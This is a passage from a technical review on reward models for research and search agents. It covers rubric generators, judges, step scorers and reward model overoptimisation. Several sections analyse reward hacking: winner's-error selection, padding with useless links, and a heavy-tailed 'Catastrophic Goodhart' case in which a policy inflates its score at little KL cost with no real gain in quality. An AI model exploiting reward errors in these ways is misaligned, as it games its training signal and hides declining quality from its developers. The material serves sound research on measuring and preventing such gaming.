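Asking labellers for slightly more than a choice has limited benefit. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers instead of two. These comparisons identify more than a single scalar reward, but the guarantees weaken as dimensions are added and become vacuous above three dimensions, one fewer than in Lv and colleagues' guidelines for research reports.

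Better weights improved results in two papers. For commercial writing tasks, *EcomWriteBench* (2026) learned weights from preference pairs and matched annotators 85.2% of the time with one set of weights for all tasks and 89.0% with separate weights for each task. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time, and improved accuracy on preference pairs by up to 5.8% over equal weights. The effect was larger after training. A small model trained on the weighted rewards improved its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of chat answers, by 41% over the base model, compared with 14% for equal weights.

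*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their marks fixed, varied how it combined them, and found no consistent gain from more elaborate weighting. The results can be reconciled because even its simplest version used model-assigned importance ratings from 1 to 5. Rough weights seem clearly better than none, but refining them helps less reliably. None of these experiments used search agents, where support and coverage may conflict more than in ordinary writing.

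### Maximising a score selects its errors

Suppose a reward model's score $U$ for a report is the report's true quality $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose that across the reports an agent might write, quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent writes 16 reports and keeps the one with the highest score.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$. Quality and error vary equally and count equally towards the score, so the chosen report has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25.

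The average error over all 16 reports is still zero in expectation. The winner's error is positive because a report is more likely to win if the reward model has overrated it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal quality and error, which with both means at zero is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

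Choosing from more reports raises both the quality and the error of the chosen report. With 1,000 reports, the expected score is 4.58 and the expected quality is 2.29. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two however many reports there are. A perfect reward model would choose a report with an expected quality of 1.77 from the original 16, so the noisy model achieves about 71% of the possible gain.

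The errors that matter most are therefore those on the best reports. A reward model can be accurate on average and still rank the best few reports poorly. The central claim of *Chasing the Tail* (2025) is that how well training on a proxy works depends more on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses than on its average accuracy. Removing weak reports from a dataset before labelling, as Lv and colleagues do, may help, although the reports an agent writes late in training can differ from any in the dataset.

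### Random error and systematic bias

If the error comes from a judge that gives slightly different marks each time, a developer can grade every report several times and average the marks. Averaging four independent gradings cuts the error's variance to a quarter, which raises the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 16 reports from 1.25 to 1.58. With enough gradings, it approaches 1.77.

Averaging does not remove an error that every grading shares. Suppose the score also rises with padding, meaning links that add nothing, and that padding varies as much as quality does and independently of it. Averaging a thousand gradings per report removes the random error but leaves a score equal to quality plus padding. The highest-scoring of 16 reports is then expected to be 1.25 standard deviations above average in both quality and padding, and more gradings won't change this. Writing more reports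 also produces more padded ones to choose from.

More votes don't remove such a bias either if the voters share it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Bradley–Terry training can produce the same problem even when no voter is biased. If many of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail or politeness even on queries where neither affected the choice.

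*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) deals with labellers who don't look. It models the log-odds of choosing one item over another as

$$\text{attention} \times (\text{difference in quality}) + \text{default}$$

where the default is whatever the labeller leans towards without examining the items. The paper proves that for any quality scores one cares to assume, there are levels of attention and defaults that reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. A larger network or a million more votes can't distinguish these explanations. Miroyan and colleagues' voters rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally. That could mean that they didn't care whether a link supported the claim, or that they cared but didn't open it. The votes alone fit both accounts, and the two call for opposite rewards. To tell them apart, a developer needs something besides votes, such as a record of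 which links each labeller opened.

In the padding example, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality can start to fall when the relation between a feature and quality changes outside the training data. Suppose the labelled reports had between zero and ten links, and those with more links were usually better researched. A reward model could reasonably learn to add a little to the score for each link. Since no labelled report had more than ten, the model might keep rewarding links beyond that point, and an agent trained to maximise the score might include sixty, even if the extra links made the report worse. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation using answer length instead of links, and they believe this kind of failure caused most of the decline they measured.

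### Quality against distance from the starting policy

To plot quality against optimisation, one needs a measure of how far training has taken the agent. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats, is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If an agent always writes a report that the starting policy wrote once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for $n = 16$.

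Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with this distance in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 family. Human labels on such a scale would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

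$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality rose for longer before it fell.

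Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Their reinforcement learning formula is less reliable, since its slope is infinite at the origin, where they say it probably doesn't hold. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a safe KL distance for one method can't serve as a limit for the other.

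Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT environment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The fall rules out the simple model of independent normal errors, in which quality always rises with the score. The experiments treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so the curves don't include any harm from labellers who misjudge reports. The real decline could start earlier for search agents, because their labellers may not open the links.

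Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified problem. Responses have independent normal qualities with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and a policy has to choose among them using $M$ comparisons while staying within a distance of $K$ nats. The average gain in quality can't exceed

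$$\sigma_V \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given query. The first limit applies because a policy that moves only $K$ nats can in effect choose among about $e^K$ candidates, and the best of that many normal draws is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the others.

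Beyond a distance of about $\log(pM)$, the labels provide no more information to guide optimisation. Adding labels raises the limit on the gain only slowly. If most responses are relevant, doubling a dataset of 5,000 comparisons raises it by about 4%. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gain rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels had no noise. They optimised by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting existing samples. The formula has not been tested with human labels or in an actual reinforcement learning run.

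### The distance penalty and heavy tails

If reward models become unreliable far from the starting policy, an obvious precaution is to charge the agent for distance. Developers subtract a multiple of KL from the reward, so that training maximises

$$E_\pi[U] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Lambert reports that most implementations still did this in 2026. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{U/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Higher-scoring outputs become more likely, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the change more extreme.

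In the example with standard normal quality and error, this policy raises average quality and average error by $1/\lambda$ each and moves $1/\lambda^2$ nats. Quality therefore rises by exactly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is a straight line in $d$, like the first term of Gao and colleagues' curves, and never declines. The penalty only determines how far along the line the policy stops. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different penalties also lay on the same curve of quality against distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect the reward.

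The penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small distance from the starting policy, with no improvement in quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns.

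Suppose the chance that a report's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one report in a billion from the starting policy is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A new policy writes such reports 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, and its distance from the starting policy is only

$$0.01 \times \log \frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} - 0.01 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

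It can do even better by seeking errors above a million once in every 100,000 reports, which adds at least as much to the average score with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, raising the average score by 10 would have required 25 nats, and half of the rise would have been real quality. Under the heavy-tailed reward, the council would almost always get the same report as before training, and very occasionally one that the reward model vastly overrates.

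Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, then average quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Their measurements of two open reward models suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the original model to raise its average reward by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also described common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The catastrophic case has therefore been proven possible, but the reward models measured so far show little sign of it. Neither group could rule out extreme scores on outputs it had not sampled.

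A bounded reward removes the heavy-tail problem, but it doesn't correct a bias in the score. DR Tulu's rubric score can't exceed 1, so no single report can raise the average by much. The standard form of GRPO has a similar effect, because it divides by the spread of scores within the group.

For unbounded rewards, Zhang and colleagues replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty to outputs that have become vastly more likely. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio between new and old probabilities. The policy that gains 10 points from overrated outputs at a KL of 0.15 nats has a Rényi divergence of 11.5, and this penalty rises rather than falls as the errors it exploits become rarer and more extreme. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers as high as 10. Under a KL penalty,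 the score from a separate, stronger reward model did not rise steadily with the training reward, while under higher-order Rényi penalties the two moved together more closely.

Light-tailed error is not sufficient either, because the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, reports within one standard deviation of average quality receive noisy scores, and all other reports receive exact ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre report with a large positive error, because exceptional reports are much rarer. As the required score rises, expected quality approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre reports need a smaller error to reach the same score.) Kwa and colleagues think some dependence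 between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

### Assumptions that search agents break

For search agents, it is especially implausible that the score's error is independent of quality. When a judge does not check links, worse support lowers an answer's quality and increases the error in its score, so error tends to rise as quality falls. The broad bus answer's poor support both makes it a bad answer and inflates its score. If finding good sources takes effort that the agent could spend on coverage, maximising the score can lower quality from the start, and a distance penalty would only slow the decline.

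KL is also a poor measure of change in an agent that searches. It compares the probabilities of the text the agent writes and leaves out the pages it retrieves. Changing a few words in a query can return manufacturers' brochures instead of transit agencies' accounts, and everything the agent writes afterwards depends on those results. Gao and colleagues noted that small, well-targeted changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and a search query is a natural place for such a change.

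Repeated selection also adds up. Xiong and colleagues trained a critic that scores several candidate actions at every step, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of four moves the policy up to 0.64 nats per step, or up to 3.2 nats over five steps, the same as picking the best of 64 complete reports. Each choice favours actions that the critic has overrated. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimisation worse, though their own experiments used single responses.

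The best-of-16 calculation treats the reports as independent draws, but 16 drafts written from the same retrieved pages share the errors and gaps in those pages. If all of them rely on the brochure, picking the best draft may improve the coverage and the prose, but the winter figures will still be missing.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem about language models assumes that the model's action fully determines the next state, as it does when the model adds a word to its own text. A live search engine can return different pages for the same query on different days, so the proof doesn't cover a whole search run. The theorem does apply to the final stage, when the agent writes its report one word at a time and nothing else changes. A heavy-tailed error in how the reward model scores that report would therefore be as easy to exploit as in an ordinary chatbot.

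## Held-out tests: how well reward models predict people's choices

Before training an agent on a reward model, developers usually check whether the model can predict choices it hasn't seen. They leave some labelled pairs out of the reward model's training data, then measure the share of these pairs in which the model scores the preferred output higher. This share is the model's preference accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%.

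A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on how hard the test pairs are. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy pairs right and 55% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 87% on a test with four easy pairs for every hard one, and 63% if the proportions are reversed. Accuracies from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

Hidden pairs also share the weaknesses of the training pairs. If the labellers never opened any links, a model will score higher on the test for repeating their mistakes.

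The test is also limited when the reward model is meant for training, because an agent's reports change as it learns to raise the score, while the test reports stay the same. If no test report has more than ten links, the test can't show how the reward model will score a report with sixty. A good result therefore applies only to reports like those in the test, though a poor result is still a good reason not to use the reward model.

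### The Tencent and Fudan rubric generator

Lv and colleagues ran this test on their rubric generator, the model that writes weighted criteria for a question. They split their 5,651 pairs of research reports into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1, with every topic in each set, which left about 570 pairs for the test.

The researchers give the generator only the question and instruct it to write 7 to 20 criteria, with a weight of 5 for essentials, 3 or 4 for important points, 1 or 2 for optional extras, and −1 or −2 for faults. Given the question, one criterion and one report, a judge then rates from 1 to 10 how well the report matches the criterion. The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and take the weighted average as the report's score $S$.

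During training, the generator writes eight rubrics for each question, and each rubric $y$ receives the reward

$$R(y) = R_{\text{pref}}(y) + R_{\text{quality}}(y) + R_{\text{format}}(y)$$

The preference term is +1 if the preferred report has the higher $S$ and −1 otherwise. The quality term is a rating from 0 to 4 by a language model that reads the question and the rubric but neither report. The format term is −1 if a program can't parse the rubric and 0 otherwise. The quality term has a wider range than the preference term, so a well-written rubric that gives the wrong report the higher score can get a higher total than a poorly written one that gives it to the right report. For example, a rubric with a quality rating of 3.5 gets a total of 2.5 if it favors the wrong report, while one rated 0.5 gets 1.5 if it favors the right report.

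The test results were as follows:

| Method | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B rates each report out of ten, no rubric | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B prompted to write rubrics | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 rates each report out of ten, no rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 prompted to write rubrics | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the quality reward | 61.5% |
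| Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the preference reward | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the full reward | 65.7% |

Preference training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from 58.5% to 65.7%. The same training raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 56.1% to 65.2%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The lead over GPT-5 is less certain. It is about 28 pairs, which could plausibly be chance if the two sets of rubrics picked different reports on more than about 200 pairs.

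Most of the improvement comes from human choices. Training on the quality reward alone gave 61.5% accuracy, and adding the quality term to the preference reward raised the number of correctly predicted pairs by only about five, which is well within chance. GPT-5 also predicted only about three more pairs correctly when it wrote rubrics than when it gave plain ratings.

Lv and colleagues also trained a generator with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model over whole outputs instead of single tokens. The two methods reached nearly identical rewards during training, but the GSPO generator's accuracy on the hidden pairs was 62.0%. In this case, the training reward did not reliably indicate how well the rubrics would predict new choices.

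The trained generator writes about 13 criteria per question, and 22% of them are penalties. One published rubric, for a report on common network failures, gives weights of 5 each to covering several kinds of failure, analysing them, and having a clear structure. Technical errors that could mislead readers have a weight of −2. The weights add up to 29, so a report full of such errors loses about 0.07 from its score, while a clear structure adds 0.17. The generator could also have given accuracy a positive weight of 5, but it didn't in this example. The judge doesn't receive the cited pages, so it has to spot errors from its own knowledge.

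### Why a fixed rubric scored near chance

The fixed rubric came from an earlier benchmark for research reports and applied the same criteria to every question. Its accuracy on 570 pairs was 48.8%. Guessing would usually give between 46% and 54%, so the result is consistent with the rubric's scores being unrelated to people's choices. This is worrying for anyone who rewards an agent for fixed qualities such as coverage and clarity, because the reward might favour the less popular report about half the time.

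Lv and colleagues also report the paired Cohen's $d$, which complicates this reading. It is the average score difference between preferred and rejected reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If scores were unrelated to preferences, $d$ would usually fall within about 0.08 of zero on a test of this size. For the fixed rubric it was 0.192, so preferred reports tended to score higher. If the differences were normally distributed, this value would correspond to an accuracy of 57.6%.

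Ties could explain the mismatch. The accuracy formula counts a tie as a miss, and broad criteria scored in whole numbers could easily give two good reports the same total. Ties on 15% of the pairs would lower 57.6% to 49%. For the trained generator, which has a longer list of weighted criteria, the same calculation gives 64.7%, close to the actual 65.7%.

A tie gives the agent no information about which report is better, whereas a wrong ranking trains it to write reports that people like less. If ties explain the result, the reward from fixed dimensions is more weak than misleading. A weak reward is still risky because a judge's biases, such as a preference for long reports, would account for a larger share of the differences between scores.

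The choice of pairs also makes fixed dimensions look worse than they might on ordinary reports. Before labelling, the researchers removed reports with obvious errors or muddled citations, which a fixed rubric may be quite good at rejecting. Such reports are probably common early in training. Later, eight reports by one well-trained agent on the same question are likely to resemble the close pairs in this test, so a fixed rubric would be less useful.

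The human labellers also worked from four fixed dimensions, and two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs. However, a person reading the bus question can work out that a complete answer should cover winter range and the depot's electricity supply, while a judge asked only whether an answer is complete may not. One compromise is to keep the fixed dimensions as headings and have a model write criteria for each question under them, as DeepResearch Bench does. A developer who wants to use the dimensions alone could first test them on close pairs of the agent's own reports, counting ties separately from errors.

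### Training the judge as well

Lv and colleagues trained the rubric writer but not the judge that applies its criteria. Three systems for general chat and instruction-following tasks train both.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a language model a question with a preferred and a rejected answer and had it write a rubric, a set of criteria that separate the two. The criteria include hard rules stated in the question, such as a length limit, and principles, such as staying focused. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model chose the preferred answer. They trained one model to write rubrics from the question alone and another to judge answers with them.

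An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics and judged with them averaged 57.7% on a set of general benchmarks, while the trained pair of models averaged 70.1%. Taking the majority of five judgements raised the pair's score to 73.0%. In one test example, the user asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose the longer, more vivid answer, which broke the limit, while the OpenRubrics judge rejected it.

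A drawback of the filter is that it tends to remove the pairs that are hardest for the model to judge. Some of the labels also came from automatic checks or existing reward models, so the system partly learned to predict the output of other software. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reproduce biases in the models and datasets they started from.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, introduced Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. It begins by imitating examples, as OpenRubrics does, and then trains the judge and the rubric writer in turn by reinforcement learning. While one trains, the other stays fixed, and both earn a reward when the judge picks the preferred answer. The judge trains first. Xu and colleagues argue that updates to the rubric writer are noisier early in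 training because each new rubric can change the judge's accuracy.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same benchmarks, or 76.2% with five votes. Its rubric writer sees only the question, so the rubrics can't contain hints about which answer is better. The writer and judge could still learn a shared pattern that happened to match the labels, such as the writer always including detail as a criterion and the judge always rewarding it.

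Both papers tested an untrained Qwen3-8B as rubric writer and judge. Its average scores were close, at 57.7% and 58.9%, but on a test of precise instruction following it scored 8.1% in one paper and 21.9% in the other. Different prompts or settings may explain the gap, but its size is a reason to be wary of comparisons that rest on a single benchmark.

### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A rubric can also lead a judge away from an answer it would have chosen on its own. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is better presented than the right one. They tested a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to judge pairs, using 300 pairs for which a model had written at least one good and one bad rubric, as graded by GPT-5. The judge chose correctly 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good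 one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5's grades depended partly on whether a rubric separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so the grading itself accounts for some of the gap between good and bad rubrics. This problem doesn't affect the random rubrics, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

C2 trains a judge to notice bad rubrics. For each labelled pair, the researchers first measure how strongly an untrained judge favours the right answer without a rubric:

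$$m_{\varnothing} = \log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

They then sample 16 rubrics and measure the same margin with each one. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both 0 and $m_{\varnothing}$, and as misleading if its margin is below both. They keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. They train the rubric writer to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one, and they train the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge labels a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

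Across four general benchmarks, C2 raised Qwen3-8B's average from 75.0% to 78.5%. Training the same model on the same 5,000 preference labels without rubrics left it at 74.7%. C2 uses about two and a half times as many tokens per judgement as the simpler judge. When the researchers gave the simpler judge extra votes to match C2's token use, C2 still led by about two points on one of the benchmarks.

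C2's advantage was largest when most rubrics were bad. As the researchers increased the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With a weaker starting model, Tulu3-8B, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when only 10% of the rubrics were bad, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics.

This approach would need changes before it could train a search agent. C2's rubric writer sees both answers as well as the question, so it writes a new rubric for each pair. GRPO compares eight or more reports at once, which is simpler with a single rubric for all of them. The experiment still shows a risk in asking a model for criteria and using them unchecked. Random rubrics had almost no average effect on Qwen3-8B, partly because helpful and harmful ones offset each other, but an agent would train on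 both kinds.

C2's scores also depended heavily on the test. The same trained system scored 91.8% on RewardBench but 63.5% on JudgeBench, which measures how well judges tell factually and logically correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Checking facts in search answers

The general systems rely on a judge's overall reading of an answer. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Search-Gen-V, a model with 4 billion parameters, for the narrower task of checking whether an answer contains particular facts. Each criterion is one factual statement, usually 10 to 20 words long, that another model extracted from web pages relevant to the question. That model finds the pages by rewriting the query repeatedly until it finds nothing new, which takes one to two hours per question on average.

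Search-Gen-V reads one paragraph of the answer at a time and marks each fact as supported, partly supported or not supported by that paragraph. A fact's final mark is the best it receives in any paragraph, and the reward is a weighted average of these final marks. A larger model, not people, produced the training labels, so the tests measure how well Search-Gen-V reproduces a larger model's marking.

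On questions from a standard set for search systems, Search-Gen-V scored an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the same model before training and 0.74 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has over 50 times as many parameters. On reports for DeepResearch Bench, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.42 before training and 0.61 for the larger model. A smaller judge is cheaper to run, which matters because reinforcement learning may require marking thousands of reports against many criteria each.

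Ma and colleagues also compared the resulting scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how comprehensive 119 reports were, and found a correlation of 0.70. This agreement is useful, but either score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, and no human rated the reports.

They consider rewards based on such facts resistant to reward hacking, because the agent has to find the right information. This is partly true, since elegant prose alone doesn't raise the reward. But the formula only adds credit for listed facts that appear in the answer, so a report that includes them all still receives the maximum if it also includes twenty invented facts or contradicts a listed fact elsewhere. "Supported" here means that the answer contains the fact, not that a cited page backs it up. A developer would need a separate penalty for false or unsupported claims. Ma and colleagues had not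 yet used Search-Gen-V to train an agent.

### Scoring single search steps

PRInTS, another model with 4 billion parameters, scores the steps of a search. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, define a step's value by how much it raises the agent's chance of reaching a known correct answer. They let the agent continue $M$ times from before the step and $M$ times from after it. If $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the shares of those continuations that succeed, the step's score is

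$$g_t = \frac{M}{2}\,(m_t - m_{t-1})$$

With eight continuations, a search that raises the number of successes from two to six gets a score of 2. The researchers used these scores, rather than human labels, to form preference pairs from alternative steps. They trained PRInTS both to predict the scores and to rank the steps in each pair. They gave less weight to pairs with similar scores, because the ranking is more likely to be due to chance in the sampling.

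A scorer also needs a record of what the agent has already found, but a long trajectory may contain many full web pages. PRInTS therefore keeps a running summary and updates it at each step from the old summary, the latest tool result and the agent's current step. When PRInTS chose steps for Qwen3-32B on three sets of questions, the agent answered 47.2% correctly with the summary, 44.1% with only the last two steps and 39.5% with the full history. The full history seems to have made the scorer's choices worse than the last two steps alone did.

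Lee and colleagues tested PRInTS by how well an agent performed when PRInTS chose its steps, instead of by preference accuracy. The agent proposed four next steps, PRInTS picked one, and the process repeated until the agent answered. Choosing steps this way raised the average score across all benchmarks from 29.5% to 38.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 62.9% to 66.8% for Tongyi DeepResearch. This test is closer to how a developer would use PRInTS, since each choice affects what the agent sees next.

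It also exposed a failure that a fixed set of pairs could have missed. On one set of questions, the gain grew from 2.5 points with two candidate steps to 8.9 points with eight, then shrank with sixteen. (This experiment is attributed to Qwen3-32B in the text but to Tongyi DeepResearch, whose results match, in the caption.) According to Lee and colleagues, a larger pool is more likely to include a step that merely looks informative, and PRInTS would pick it over a step that gave the correct answer. The agent then kept searching until it ran out of steps, even though it had already produced the answer. This winner's error from best-of-$n$ selection appeared with only sixteen candidates. Reinforcement learning would probably put more pressure on the reward model, and the researchers had not yet tried PRInTS as a training reward.

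The systems differ in what they see, how they learn and what their tests measure:

| System | Input | Training signal | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Fudan generator | Question | Human choices between reports | Accuracy on close pairs of reports | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| OpenRubrics | Question, then both answers | Filtered example rubrics and judgements | Accuracy on general tasks | 57.7% | 70.1% |
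| Rubric-ARM | Question, then both answers | Whether the judge picks the preferred answer | Accuracy on general tasks | 58.9% | 74.8% |
| C2 | Question and both answers | Preferences and each rubric's effect on the judge | Accuracy on four general benchmarks | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Search-Gen-V | A paragraph and a list of facts | A larger model's marks | F1 against a larger model's marks | 0.58 | 0.72 |
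| PRInTS | Running summary, latest result and a proposed step | Success of sampled continuations | Correct final answers by Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 38.8% |

For PRInTS, "before" means the agent running without PRInTS. Only the OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM figures come from the same set of benchmarks, though C2's tests include some of those benchmarks.

### Finding out what a reward model prefers

An accuracy figure doesn't reveal why a reward model chose one answer over another. OpenAI researchers tried to recover the reasons by searching for a written rubric that would make a judge choose as the reward model does. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call the method ARGO. A language model proposes rubrics, a fixed judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics that minimise

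$$E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(A \succ B),\; P_{\text{judge}}(A \succ B \mid \text{rubric})\big)\big]$$

The judge therefore has to match how strongly the reward model prefers an answer, as well as which answer it prefers.

They applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. The first was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the second on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The best rubrics for the first favoured lists, code and other concrete output, even with minor inaccuracies. They also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and penalised refusing to guess. The rubrics for the second favoured direct answers and accuracy, and penalised invented details. Some of the difference may be because the two groups saw different questions and answers.

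On the bus question, the first reward model would probably prefer the broad answer, which gives a confident figure for winter range, to the narrow answer, which states that no reliable figures were found. ARGO also found that a reward model for web pages gave more weight to content and layout than to whether a page worked. In one example, the model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

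The early rubrics for the expert group often contained gates, such as a cap on the overall score for invented references. Later rubrics dropped most of the gates and matched the reward model more often. Gates may still be a good safeguard. ARGO was meant to reproduce the reward model's choices, and if that model does not apply a strict cap, a rubric that does will disagree with it.

For the first group, the final rubrics were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original votes. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the votes. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that the rubrics came closer to what users wanted.

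An accuracy of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained. A rare quirk, such as a large bonus for reports with sixty links, would hardly affect agreement on ordinary answers, yet an agent could find it during training, so ARGO is better suited to finding common biases. A developer could then change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and check whether the reward model's score moves as the rubric predicts. It's unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour from the agent, which Sodhi and colleagues leave to future work.

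### Tuning a judge on fifteen examples

A judge can overfit even if its parameters never change, because developers revise its instructions until it agrees with a set of labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After developers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories, its ratings exactly matched the reference labels on 80% of them. With the same instructions, they matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

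The judge matched 12 of 15 labels at first, then 28 of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Even without tuning, 15 examples would have been too few to estimate the match rate reliably, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

Part of the drop may come from the labels rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers rated the original 15 directories, but a language model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. Where the judge's output differed from that model's labels, the engineers might sometimes have agreed with the judge.

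Wahi then tried to improve agreement on the full set. Four rounds of changes, including tighter definitions and rules for known faults, lowered it from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the reasons before the rating, rather than after, raised it to 51.9%. This was the only clear improvement, but it amounted to five of the 54 directories, and every round used the same 54. A developer who tunes a judge for research reports this way would need a separate set of human-labelled reports, not used in any revision, to measure its accuracy.

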